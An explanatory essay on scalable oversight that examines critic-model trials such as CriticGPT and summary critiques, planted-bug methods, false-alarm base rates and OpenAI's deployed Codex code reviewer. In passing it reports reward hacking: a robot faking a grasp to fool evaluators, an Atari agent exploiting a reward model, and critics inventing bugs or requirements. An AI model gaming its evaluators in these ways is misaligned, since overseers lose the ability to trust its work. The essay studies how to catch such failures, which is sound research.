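# What Beating Human Critics on Checkable Tasks Implies for Overseeing Superhuman Systems

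## What the studies measured and what is inferred from them

A critic is a language model that reads a task and an answer to it, then writes a critique pointing out specific errors in the answer. Critics now find more errors in computer code than paid human reviewers do. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reported an early result of this kind from OpenAI. The trials mostly counted errors on tasks where someone can confirm afterwards whether an error is real. Many researchers hope that people with such help will be able to oversee AI systems more capable than themselves, but the trials did not measure this. That hope depends on several further claims, some of which could be false even if every trial result is right.

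### Training on human judgement

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked different answers to the same request. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. They then adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. This last stage increases predicted approval, and approval tracks quality only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones.

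An early study showed that human evaluators can reward behavior that only looks correct. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips, which took a person less than an hour. The method suited this task well because a backflip is hard to define in code but easy to recognize. Another robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping, and the evaluators rewarded it. Because the researchers noticed this, they were able to fix it by adding lines to the image that made depth easier to judge.

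A language model's mistakes get harder to notice as the model improves. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) called this a "fundamental limitation" of RLHF: as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become more subtle, and raters miss more of them. Common alignment methods still depend on people. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) lists human demonstrations, preference labels and RLHF among them.

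Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people correctly judge AI outputs that they could not judge correctly unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human attention and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. The 2022 definition is the relevant one for superhuman systems. According to the same paper, there is no known documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight method in production. The overseer is the person, or in some experiments the weaker model, whose judgement decides whether an output is accepted or rewarded.

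### The plan behind critics

OpenAI published an example that shows why a critique might help an overseer. The task was to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. The critic wrote that a folder with a similar name (such as "/safedir2") would also pass the check, and that a link pointing elsewhere could get around it. A reviewer could easily miss the problem with similar names, but after reading the critique could confirm it by trying one such folder.

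In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues had built a general plan on this asymmetry, called recursive reward modelling. People first train a model, A₁, on a task whose results they can judge by themselves. A₁ then helps them judge the results of a more capable model, A₂, while they train it. A₂ helps them judge A₃, and so on. One of their examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading and rating whole novels would take people too long, so other models summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and people can train a model to do it with ordinary feedback.

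A critic is one kind of A₁. Without an assistant, training looks for an answer x that passes a person's check, written ∃x φ(x). With a critic, the target becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), meaning that there is an answer x that survives every objection y. The model proposes x, the critic looks for the most damaging y, and the person only has to decide whether that one objection holds against that answer. Each further assistant adds another quantifier to the formula. The person's work stays small, but only if the critic finds the damaging objection whenever there is one.

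The plan also assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, its lead author, defended this assumption in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) by pointing out that spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and that people choose smartphones they could not build. But checking a bare "yes" or "no" can be as hard as answering the question, although Leike and colleagues thought that also asking for an explanation would usually make checking easier than answering. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) described a harder case in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, where evaluating a plan for climate change may require answering complex economic questions, which may in turn depend on climate predictions.

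Leike and colleagues did not present the scheme as a finished solution. If people forget to assess some aspect of the result, the next model may optimize that aspect in any direction. They also did not know whether one model's mistakes would grow or shrink when the next was trained. If one could bound the errors, the argument for trusting the whole chain would resemble a proof by induction. In the 2023 talk, Leike named the related difficulty of knowing when to trust the assistant, since the higher assistants do work that people cannot check directly. McAleese and colleagues described critique as only the first step of recursive reward modelling and did not know whether it would work for the later steps.

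### Checkable and fuzzy tasks

Ground truth is the correct verdict on an answer, known independently of the critic's verdict. A task is checkable if someone can find the ground truth by running code, checking a proof or consulting a record of an error that the experimenters planted. Adding up a restaurant bill is checkable because anyone can add the figures again.

A fuzzy task, such as picking the better of two wedding speeches, has no clear criteria of success, and competent experts may disagree about it. Fuzzy tasks need not be hard to oversee. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts recognizing a bus in a picture as fuzzy because it is hard to specify exactly what makes the answer right, but people judge it easily. Its concern is only with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which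 human judgement is also systematically wrong. Research has many such tasks. For example, physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, although the evidence did not support it.

The word "systematically" is important in that definition because raters' random mistakes partly cancel over thousands of comparisons, but when raters all make the same mistake, the reward model learns it as a preference.

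### Five steps from the trials to superhuman systems

One can break the inference from the trial results to the oversight of superhuman systems into five claims:

1. Detection: critics find more real errors than human reviewers do, on tasks where someone can confirm the errors.
2. Judgement: people who read the critiques judge the answers more accurately.
3. Gap: this still holds when the system under review is more capable than its judge.
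4. Transfer: it holds on tasks where nobody can confirm an error.
5. Pressure: it holds when developers train models on the resulting judgements, so that the outputs get better and do not merely pass.

Detection has two parts, recall (the share of real errors that a critic finds) and precision (the share of its claims that are true). A critic can raise its recall by making more claims, though this lowers its precision somewhat, so a count of errors found is of little use without a count of false alarms.

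False alarms also mean that better detection does not guarantee better judgement, because a reader who believes an invented error marks down a good answer. Saunders and colleagues came closer to testing whether detection improves judgement than a contest between model and human does, because they gave the critiques to people. Contractors with model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in short summaries than contractors without them. However, some of the extra flaws were trivial, and finding more flaws does not necessarily lead to a more accurate verdict. A critic that found fewer errors than a human reviewer could still improve judgement if it found different ones.

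The capability gap is how much better the overseen system is than its overseer at a given task. Critics can improve along with the systems they review, which people mostly cannot do. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models generally got better at criticizing their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticize. They also found that on summaries, the models were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at stating the flaws, and this difference did not shrink with model size. A critic doesn't help the overseer when it detects a flaw but does not state it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments with four games, in which every oversight method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

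It helps to weigh evidence about gap and transfer separately, because a result from one kind of task can be strong evidence about one step and almost none about the other. Chess can have a large gap and needs no transfer, because a judge far weaker than the program can still see who won. Economic policy can need transfer even without a gap, since two equally able economists may be unable to settle which of them is right. The two are easy to confuse, and *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) calls supervising a smarter agent and supervising hard tasks equivalent "in some sense", since hard tasks need smart agents and smart agents are given hard tasks.

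Pressure differs from the other steps because it concerns what happens after the judging. An overseer who catches 95% of errors in a fixed set of answers may do much worse once training has favored the errors the overseer misses. Leike and colleagues reproduced an Atari example in which an agent trained against a fixed reward model, and the reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the real game score collapsed. Researchers could see the collapse because the game provided a score to compare against. McAleese and colleagues assumed that better error-catching would produce better models but did not test this, because running the full training with and without critics cost too much. They noted that the assumption could fail if critics remove some human biases from the ratings but introduce consistent new ones.

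An optimist concludes that the trials support the plan and that the remaining steps look manageable. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) took this view, calling the 50% result surprisingly strong because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people, which left little room for help. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) added that people need only a model about as good as they are at alignment research, whose work they can still read, and that this model can take on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. The same essay acknowledged that models were not yet really superhuman and that a good part of a year's work on hard fuzzy tasks had brought little progress. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), the researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that overseeing systems smarter than humans was the crucial problem and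 still an untested one.

To a skeptic, the trials establish little beyond error detection on checkable tasks, which is one part of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues hold that on fuzzy tasks, which are hard to supervise, human approval does not show that an output is correct, and that training for approval concentrates a model's mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. On this view, a good record on code could do harm if it gave people confidence in safety verdicts that nobody can check. A skeptic can still think scalable oversight is possible. Bowkis and colleagues consider it one of the two leading candidate solutions, though they doubt that existing methods are enough.

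### Why researchers began with checkable tasks

Scoring a critic requires ground truth. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had no objective way to validate a summary or a critique of one, and they warned that a misleading critique of a good summary might look just like a sound critique of a poor one. When two people compared critiques for helpfulness, they agreed only about 75% of the time. The team wanted to move to harder tasks with more objective answers, and suggested programming, mathematics, cryptic crosswords and questions about whole books.

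In the 2023 talk, Leike described three conflicting requirements for a test task: it should come from the real world, be too difficult for people to evaluate unaided, and have ground truth. Real tasks that people cannot evaluate usually lack ground truth. Leike credited William Saunders with the solution of planting errors. Researchers take a real request and answer, then add a subtle flaw to the answer. In a randomized trial, they show each evaluator either the original or the altered answer, with or without help, and count how often the evaluator finds the flaw. CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues trained, learned largely from code with planted bugs.

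Planting an error lets researchers check whether a critic found it, but not whether the critic's other objections are true, so measuring precision still depends on someone's judgement. A listener at the talk also objected that an assistant might detect traces of the tampering without understanding the flaw. Leike conceded that such cues could be hard to remove.

Other researchers use a weak model in place of the human and a stronger model in place of the superhuman system. They also need ground truth, to compare how well the strong model performs under weak supervision with how well it performs when trained on correct labels. Anthropic said in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it chose a problem of this kind because it has a single, objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

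## Controlled trials of model critics against human critics

Two OpenAI trials, published in 2022 and 2024, began this line of research. In the 2022 trial, a model wrote worse critiques than people did but still helped them find flaws. In the 2024 trial, a model critic outscored paid code reviewers. The models in both trials are now far out of date, so their exact scores matter less than how the researchers obtained them and what kinds of mistakes the critics made.

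### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues worked with short summaries that cover one aspect of a text. One text was a story about a quiet king who did everything himself, and its closing words revealed that he was Steve from the video game Minecraft. One answer gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the video game.

Contractors wrote thousands of such critiques, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. The same model also learned to write the summaries, so as a critic it should be able to recognize any mistake it could recognize as a writer. Because the model only imitated people, it was unlikely to raise an objection that no contractor would have thought of.

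In a direct comparison, contractors found the model's critiques helpful substantially less often than critiques by other people. The comparison covered only summaries in which people had already found a flaw, which probably favored the human critiques a little.

The main experiment tested whether the model's critiques helped people find flaws. For each question, the team collected three summaries: one by the model, one written honestly by a contractor, and one by the same contractor with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Six contractors who had not seen the text before then searched for flaws with no time limit. Two reviewed each summary, one with the model's critiques and one without. The assisted contractors saw up to eight critiques, which they could adopt with a click and then edit.

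On summaries written by the model, unaided contractors found a flaw 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With the model's critiques to help them, they found a flaw 78% of the time and gave an average rating of 4.9. They took about as long either way. The increase was largest for minor flaws and for complaints that a summary had left something out, but contractors with help also recorded more major and critical flaws. Most of the extra flaws came directly from the model's critiques, and contractors edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. In an earlier run, four critiques gave a little more than half the benefit of eight.

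These figures could mean that the contractors noticed real flaws they would otherwise have missed, or that they accepted whatever the model offered. The deliberate flaws help to distinguish these explanations, because the writer of each misleading summary had recorded what was wrong with it and later checked what the other contractors had found. Contractors found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without, each with a standard error of about 5 points. The writers judged 71% of the critiques from contractors with help to be valid, against 73% from those without, so help raised recall without a noticeable loss of precision.

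The results on deliberate flaws are the best evidence in the trial because they do not depend on a contractor's opinion of what counts as a flaw. Even with help, contractors missed more than half of these flaws in texts short enough to check in about ten minutes.

A model critic evidently doesn't have to match people to help them. Unaided contractors recorded an average of only 0.62 valid critiques per misleading summary, which left plenty for even a mediocre critic to add, and contractors with help recorded 0.96. Readers need a way to reject bad suggestions quickly, and with short summaries they can check each suggestion against the text.

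### Flaws a model can recognize but does not state

Saunders and colleagues also tried to measure how much the model left unsaid. They had it write two answers to the same question and compared three ways of choosing between them:

- **Generation (G):** take either answer at random.
- **Discrimination (D):** take the answer that the model itself rates as less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critique (C):** have the model criticize both answers, have a person rate how severe the flaws are, and take the answer with the milder ones.

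People then judged the quality of the chosen answers. If D does better than C, the model can recognize some flaws that it does not describe in a way people can use. D did better than C on summaries, and this gap did not shrink as the models grew.

The result varied by task. Among four artificial tasks for which a program supplied the ground truth, D was ahead on logic puzzles, but C was ahead on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. Part of the reason may be that this design favors C. A reliable checker tests each critique before it counts, so the model can raise objections it has little confidence in without penalty if they are wrong.

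It is also unclear how much of the gap on summaries comes from real reasons the model failed to give. A model might recognize a careless contractor's writing style and rate the summary lower without finding anything wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues expected such clues to make the gap harder to close on realistic tasks than on artificial ones.

McAleese and colleagues later found, by contrast, that critics could catch bugs in code that classifiers missed. They trained classifiers to tell code with a planted bug from good code, then looked at the tenth of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics caught the planted bug in about 54% of these. The team concluded that training a classifier was not enough to bring out everything a model could report, and left the question open.

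### How the CriticGPT trial worked

CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT whose code it reviewed both belonged to the GPT-4 family. McAleese and colleagues took real requests to ChatGPT, kept those where at least half the lines of the response were Python, and treated the largest block of code as the answer. Every answer in their two test sets contained a known bug.

One set contained natural bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes. For each one, an earlier rater had given the answer a low score and described a clear problem with it. The other set contained planted bugs. For each of these, a contractor added a subtle bug to ChatGPT's code, then described it as if they had just caught it in a code review. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule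 made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both researchers and models.

Contractors selected the planted bugs partly for getting past a model critic, which put the model critics at a disadvantage. The natural bugs favored people, because a person had already caught every one of them. They were also easier to find and less severe than the planted bugs. A set collected this way cannot include the natural bugs that people overlook, which are the ones an overseer most needs help finding.

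The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who worked on ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique. They could run the code and look things up in reference manuals. They could also decline a task, but did so only 4% of the time.

Other contractors then rated the critiques. Each rater saw a description of the known bug and four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. The rater scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it mentioned the known bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick (a trivial complaint) or an invented bug, and how good it was overall.

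Asking about the known bug is a stricter test than asking whether a critic flags the code, because a critic that objects to nearly everything will flag most faulty programs, often for the wrong reason. For example, in *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), a study of models that review chip designs, an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74% of the faulty designs faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

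CriticGPT's training followed the same RLHF recipe as ChatGPT's, except that contractors ranked critiques instead of ordinary answers. The team then added a search step. It repeatedly made the critic quote another passage of the code and comment on it, which produced 28 candidate critiques for each answer. Of these, the program chose the one with the highest value of

s + λh

where s is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a number that the researchers set. A higher λ favors longer critiques, and so recall over precision.

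### What the raters preferred

McAleese and colleagues summarized the ratings as Elo scores, a system best known from chess. If two sources of critiques, A and B, have scores R_A and R_B, the estimated probability that a rater prefers A's critique is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A tie counts as half a win for each side. The win rate depends only on the difference between the scores. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is about 0.56, and A's win rate is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 200-point lead gives a win rate of 76%, and a 300-point lead gives 85%.

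On planted bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of at least 240 points. On natural bugs they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time, a lead of about 90 points. The paper gives a 69% confidence interval for the second figure, from 60.5% to 65.1%. A conventional 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide and would still lie well above 50%. (OpenAI's announcement also gives a figure of 63% for natural bugs, but that one compares CriticGPT's critiques with ChatGPT's, and the match is a coincidence.)

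Raters' preferences are an imperfect measure of bug detection because raters also respond to style and length. But CriticGPT also caught substantially more planted bugs than the human reviewers did, as did ChatGPT with only a prompt. Training for the task helped further. The team roughly extrapolated that matching its effect with a larger model alone would have taken about thirty times as much pretraining compute.

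The reviewers were typical of the people who did this work for ChatGPT, not the best that could be hired. The team attributed their lower scores to shorter reviews, gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and the difficulty of the bugs, in that order.

Human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, which in turn contained fewer than ChatGPT's. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as comprehensive as the originals and contained fewer invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues printed one review of a short encryption program in which at least one of CriticGPT's comments describes a bug that does not exist. All the comments are specific and confident, and a reader who did not know the library would probably struggle to tell which to ignore.

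Later comparisons on scientific papers also had mixed results. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, important and well supported, against 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But they judged 92% of the best human reviewers' criticisms to be correct, against 82% to 86% for the three models in the study.

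At the 2026 AAAI conference, all 22,977 main-track papers that reached the full review stage received an AI review as well as human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports a survey in which authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead for spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor issues. The survey is weaker evidence than the blind ratings of CriticGPT because respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews came from the AI.

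### Why the researchers planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues wanted a method that would eventually work on long, open-ended tasks with no automatic test of correctness. On such tasks, a rater has trouble comparing two critiques. One critique may make an obscure claim that the rater cannot confirm, and both may miss a problem that the rater also misses. The rater may then choose the critique that reads better.

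A planted bug gives the rater something definite to look for. When two raters compared critiques of ordinary, low-rated ChatGPT code, they often disagreed about which critique was better. They agreed significantly more often when the code contained a planted bug and they had a description of it. Agreement was highest on whether a critique mentioned that bug.

Training on planted bugs also produced better critics. Versions of CriticGPT trained only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code did far worse on both planted and natural bugs, as scored by GPT-4 rather than human raters. The researchers suspected that raters' disagreements over those critiques had led to a worse reward model.

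CriticGPT's method relied on ground truth in both training and testing, which is a problem for transferring it to tasks where nobody can confirm an error. Someone who changes a "less than" sign in a working program can check that the program is now broken, but someone who changes an assumption in an economic forecast may not know whether the forecast got worse. On a task like that, researchers would lose the means of scoring a critic and much of the training signal that made CriticGPT effective.

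However, to plant an error, a person only needs to know that a particular change makes an answer worse, which can be much easier than knowing whether the original answer was right. A historian who can't settle an essay's main argument can still make the essay worse by swapping two dates. But the errors people can plant with confidence may be the ones that are easy to confirm, and a critic that learns from them may become good at finding only that kind.

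CriticGPT showed some signs of this. Before the team added the search step, the model had learned to leave many types of error out of its critiques if they were rare among the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues listed the difference between planted and natural bugs as one of the main limits of their work, and suggested training models to plant errors more like those models make naturally.

Mahmud later used 42 chip designs to measure how much easier planted errors can be to catch than real ones. Each design came in a correct version, one with a real mistake by a code-writing model, and one in which a program had changed a single operator. The twelve models reviewing them missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. One possible reason is that a swapped operator stands out, while a model's own mistake sits inside code that the model generated to look right. CriticGPT's planted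 bugs were less crude, since people wrote them and tested them against a critic.

Planted errors can also leave the traces of tampering that worried the listener at Leike's 2023 talk. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used a language model to insert contradictions into published AI papers. Human raters read 50 of these contradictions and found that 34% did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences. McAleese and colleagues had used their classifiers partly to check for such traces, and found that small models had trouble telling tampered code from other code. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) similarly reports that human judges with more than five years of Python experience could not reliably tell bugs planted by a language model from natural ones. Careful planting can therefore hide the traces, at least in code, but the planted errors may still differ in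 kind from natural ones.

### False alarms and base rates

Every answer in the CriticGPT test sets contained a bug, so the trial could not measure how often the critic would flag a correct answer. That rate matters a great deal in practice because most answers from a good model are correct.

A hypothetical critic flags 80% of faulty answers and 20% of good ones. If 5% of the 1,000 answers it reviews are faulty, it flags 40 of the 50 faulty answers and 190 of the 950 good ones, so only 40 of its 230 flags, or about 17%, are correct. If half of the answers were faulty, the same critic would raise 400 correct flags and 100 false ones, so 80% would be correct.

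In general, if r is the critic's recall, f the share of good answers on which it raises a false alarm, and b the share of answers that are faulty (the base rate), then

share of alarms that are true = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

As the overseen model improves, b falls, and if the critic's r and f stay fixed, a growing share of its alarms are false. At a base rate of 5%, the critic in the example would have to reduce the share of good answers it wrongly flags from 20% to about 4% for half of its alarms to be true.

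On real code, f varies widely between models. Mahmud gave twelve models 114 pairs of chip designs, each with one correct and one faulty version, and showed them one version at a time. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Sometimes they misapplied a rule of the language, and sometimes they invented a requirement that was not in the specification.

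Two of these models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4, each missed 3.5% of the faulty designs, so they had the same recall. But Haiku rejected only 1.8% of the correct designs, while GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9%. If 5% of designs were faulty, about 74% of Haiku's alarms would be true, compared with about 15% of GPT-5.4's. The 74% is a rough estimate because Haiku rejected just two of the 114 correct designs. Still, the result shows that a model critic can have a low rate of false alarms.

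Recall can be low even when false alarms are common. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested an AI auditor on short Python functions that had passed the tests visible to their author but might fail hidden ones. The auditor read each function eight times, and a serious objection in any reading counted as an alarm. It caught 30% of the faulty functions and raised an alarm on 16% of the correct ones. If 5% of the functions were faulty, about one alarm in eleven would be true. A single reading caught only about 11% of the faulty functions. Dong concluded that a recall figure does not carry over to a new setting without the false-alarm rate that came with it.

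Some of a critic's apparent mistakes are errors in the ground truth, even on code. Dong had two models rate 57 faulty functions that the auditors had missed, and both judged that in 44 of them the specification did not determine what the hidden tests expected. Six designs in Mahmud's original collection accounted for half of all the missed bugs, but Mahmud removed them because the supposedly faulty versions worked and had failed their tests only because of a quirk of the simulator.

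A false alarm does more damage when the reader cannot check it. A reader who can run the code and see that it works loses a few minutes, but one who cannot check has to either believe the critic or ignore it. Ignoring every alarm makes the critic useless, but if only one in six is true, believing them all means rejecting far more good answers than faulty ones.

### From finding errors to judging answers

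The CriticGPT trial showed that a model critic found more real bugs in short Python programs than paid reviewers did. The evidence on whether model critiques help people judge work correctly is mixed. In the summary trial, people with a model's help found more of the deliberate flaws, which a person must notice to judge a misleading summary correctly. But both teams also tried to measure the accuracy of people's verdicts directly, and neither could show that model critiques improved it.

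Saunders and colleagues first asked contractors which of two answers was better, and treated the combined judgment of five unaided people as correct. Critiques written by people made a single contractor significantly more accurate, while the model's critiques produced small gains that were not statistically significant. Detecting an effect this way required a lot of labeling, so the team switched to counting flaws.

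McAleese and colleagues had better ground truth for their attempt, which used problems like those in programming competitions. They paired a solution that passed all the tests with one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the correct one without running the code, and some of them saw a critique of each solution. The critiques did not help significantly. Contractors became less accurate as the problems got harder, so a good critique could have helped, but the critic could not spot the bugs either.

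The researchers suspected that the comparison was uneven because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, while the critic got a single attempt at each critique. They had also used an early critic without the search step. The result therefore can't be used to judge current critics, but it does show that success at finding bugs in everyday code did not carry over to better verdicts on harder code, even though both tasks are checkable.

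False claims may explain part of this. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing bugs that the model had invented.

The trials barely test the capability gap, as OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledged for its summary task. Some of CriticGPT's reviewers lacked the knowledge needed to judge a bug, which is a kind of gap, but another programmer could have filled it. The code was also short. Answers in the training data averaged about 300 to 400 tokens (word fragments), and the critic never had to navigate a project with several files. The trial covered only bugs that a critic could point to in one place, while real mistakes can be spread across a program. OpenAI added that even an expert with a model's help may not be able to evaluate the answer to an extremely complex task.

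The CriticGPT trial did not test whether its results transfer beyond code, apart from an audit of ChatGPT answers that were mostly not code. It also did not test the critic under optimization pressure, so McAleese and colleagues could not say how many false claims were worth accepting to catch more bugs.

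## Automated code review in daily use

Every program in the CriticGPT trial was short and contained a known bug. OpenAI's later code reviewer, part of its coding model Codex, works on large projects, where many changes are fine and nobody has a list of the bugs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes lessons from deploying it. The reviewer checks pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that someone normally checks before merging them. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every one inside the company.

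Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, presented this as scalable oversight in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no known use of such a method in production at a leading laboratory. Whether the two conflict depends on the definition of scalable oversight. The reviewer makes better use of limited human attention, but it is a weaker example of supervising systems that outperform people, because an engineer who doubts a comment can usually still check it.

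### Access to the whole project

Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the lines that a change added or removed, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but a change can look fine by itself and still break something elsewhere. For example, changing a function to return distances in miles breaks any file that still expects kilometers.

Trębacz and colleagues had people evaluate reviewers' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could read all the project's files and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for code review improved the results further.

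Instructions alone could not do this, since telling GPT-5 to report more or fewer problems only traded precision against recall.

Running code probably helps because the reviewer can test a suspicion before reporting it. This advantage would disappear on many fuzzy tasks, such as judging a research plan, where there is nothing to run. Even on code, the reviewer has to guess what the developer intended, as Trębacz pointed out.

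### The value of a finding

OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for precision. Trębacz and colleagues argued that people bypass a safety tool if it is slow or noisy, however sound it is technically. They wanted the reviewer to make a comment only when the expected benefit outweighed the cost of reading and checking it. They wrote the value of a finding as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

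where C_saved is the cost that a correct finding avoids, C_verification is the cost of having a person check it, and C_false alarm is the further damage if it is wrong. Even a correct comment can have negative value, such as one about a typo in someone's private research notebook.

Suppose a comment has an 80% chance of being correct. Fixing the bug now would save 60 minutes, and a false alarm would lose 10. If checking the comment takes 5 minutes, its value is

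0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 41 minutes

If checking takes 50 minutes, its value is

0.8 × 60 − 50 − 0.2 × 10 = −4 minutes

The comment is equally likely to be correct in both cases. Even a critic that was never wrong would lose time overall if each bug it caught saved 60 minutes but took longer than that to confirm.

Checking a review comment can take a long time. Trębacz described several occasions of thinking that a comment was wrong and discovering only after an hour's work that Codex was right. OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to evaluate comments, and they found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they hadn't written the code. Open-source maintainers face a similar problem with the backlog of security flaws that AI has found.

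Even an hour of checking is worthwhile if the bug would have taken a service offline for a day. For a more capable system, both the time needed to check a finding and the harm from missing a real one could grow, and we can't tell from the formula which would grow faster.

The example suggests why people might stop checking. Without the 50 minutes of checking, the comment appears to save 46 minutes instead of wasting 4. But that assumes a false alarm still wastes only 10 minutes, and someone who believes a false alarm may rewrite code that worked.

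The formula also has a drawback for oversight, because a reviewer tuned to it will leave out suspicions that are uncertain or slow to check. This is a sensible default for a busy engineer, and projects can change it. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* explains how to write custom review rules and request a separate security review. But if the code came from a system more capable than its overseers, the suspicions hardest to check might be the ones the overseers most need to hear.

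### Reviewers used in training

OpenAI also uses automated checks while training models to write code, and these need almost the opposite settings. Trębacz and colleagues wanted the training checks to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepted false alarms, which do much less harm when no engineer has to read each verdict. The checks can also use extra information about the task to enforce instructions precisely. A reviewer that serves people often has only an incomplete specification and must avoid claiming to know what the author wanted.

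Using one reviewer both to train a coding model and to review code for people could make it bad at both. A coding model that trains too hard against a reviewer may learn to write whatever the reviewer scores highly, such as overly cautious or stylized code that frustrates the people who later review it. This is a mild form of the pressure step. OpenAI therefore trains Codex to review code for people as a separate task, and monitors how well the resulting reviewer grades code that Codex writes.

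Trębacz said that deployment could supply extra training signals for recursive reward modelling, including whether developers liked a comment or changed their code after it. If OpenAI trains on those responses, it matters how reliably they indicate real bugs.

### What a code change says about a comment

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. In OpenAI's own engineering work, authors changed the code after 52.7% of comments. More than 80% of the reactions people left on comments were positive.

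*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure from outside the company. It examined comments by coding agents in 341 open-source Python projects. Developers had marked 54.8% of 2,267 Codex comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for GitHub Copilot. However, "resolved" only means that someone closed the discussion. Copilot's higher rate also doesn't show that it finds more real bugs, because its resolved comments were often about documentation or alternative ways to write the code, while about 89% of Codex's concerned functional defects.

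An author's response to a review comment can be a misleading sign of whether the comment was correct. Some authors will change harmless code because that is easier than arguing with the reviewer, and others will ignore a real bug. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, looked at 383 code suggestions by AI reviewers that developers had discussed but not adopted. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of cases, but in another 24.0% the developer fixed the problem another way. Most ignored comments leave no such evidence. In the data Cynthia and colleagues collected, only about 7% of unresolved comments had received a reply.

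A change made in response to a correct review comment may not fix the bug. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should accept only positive quantities. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3, and the author adds a check for negative numbers, but the function still accepts zero. Alenezi also tested a rule that counts a problem as resolved once the lines under the comment have changed. In simulated project histories, the rule wrongly counted the problem as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still present. These histories deliberately included incomplete and reversed repairs, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in real projects.

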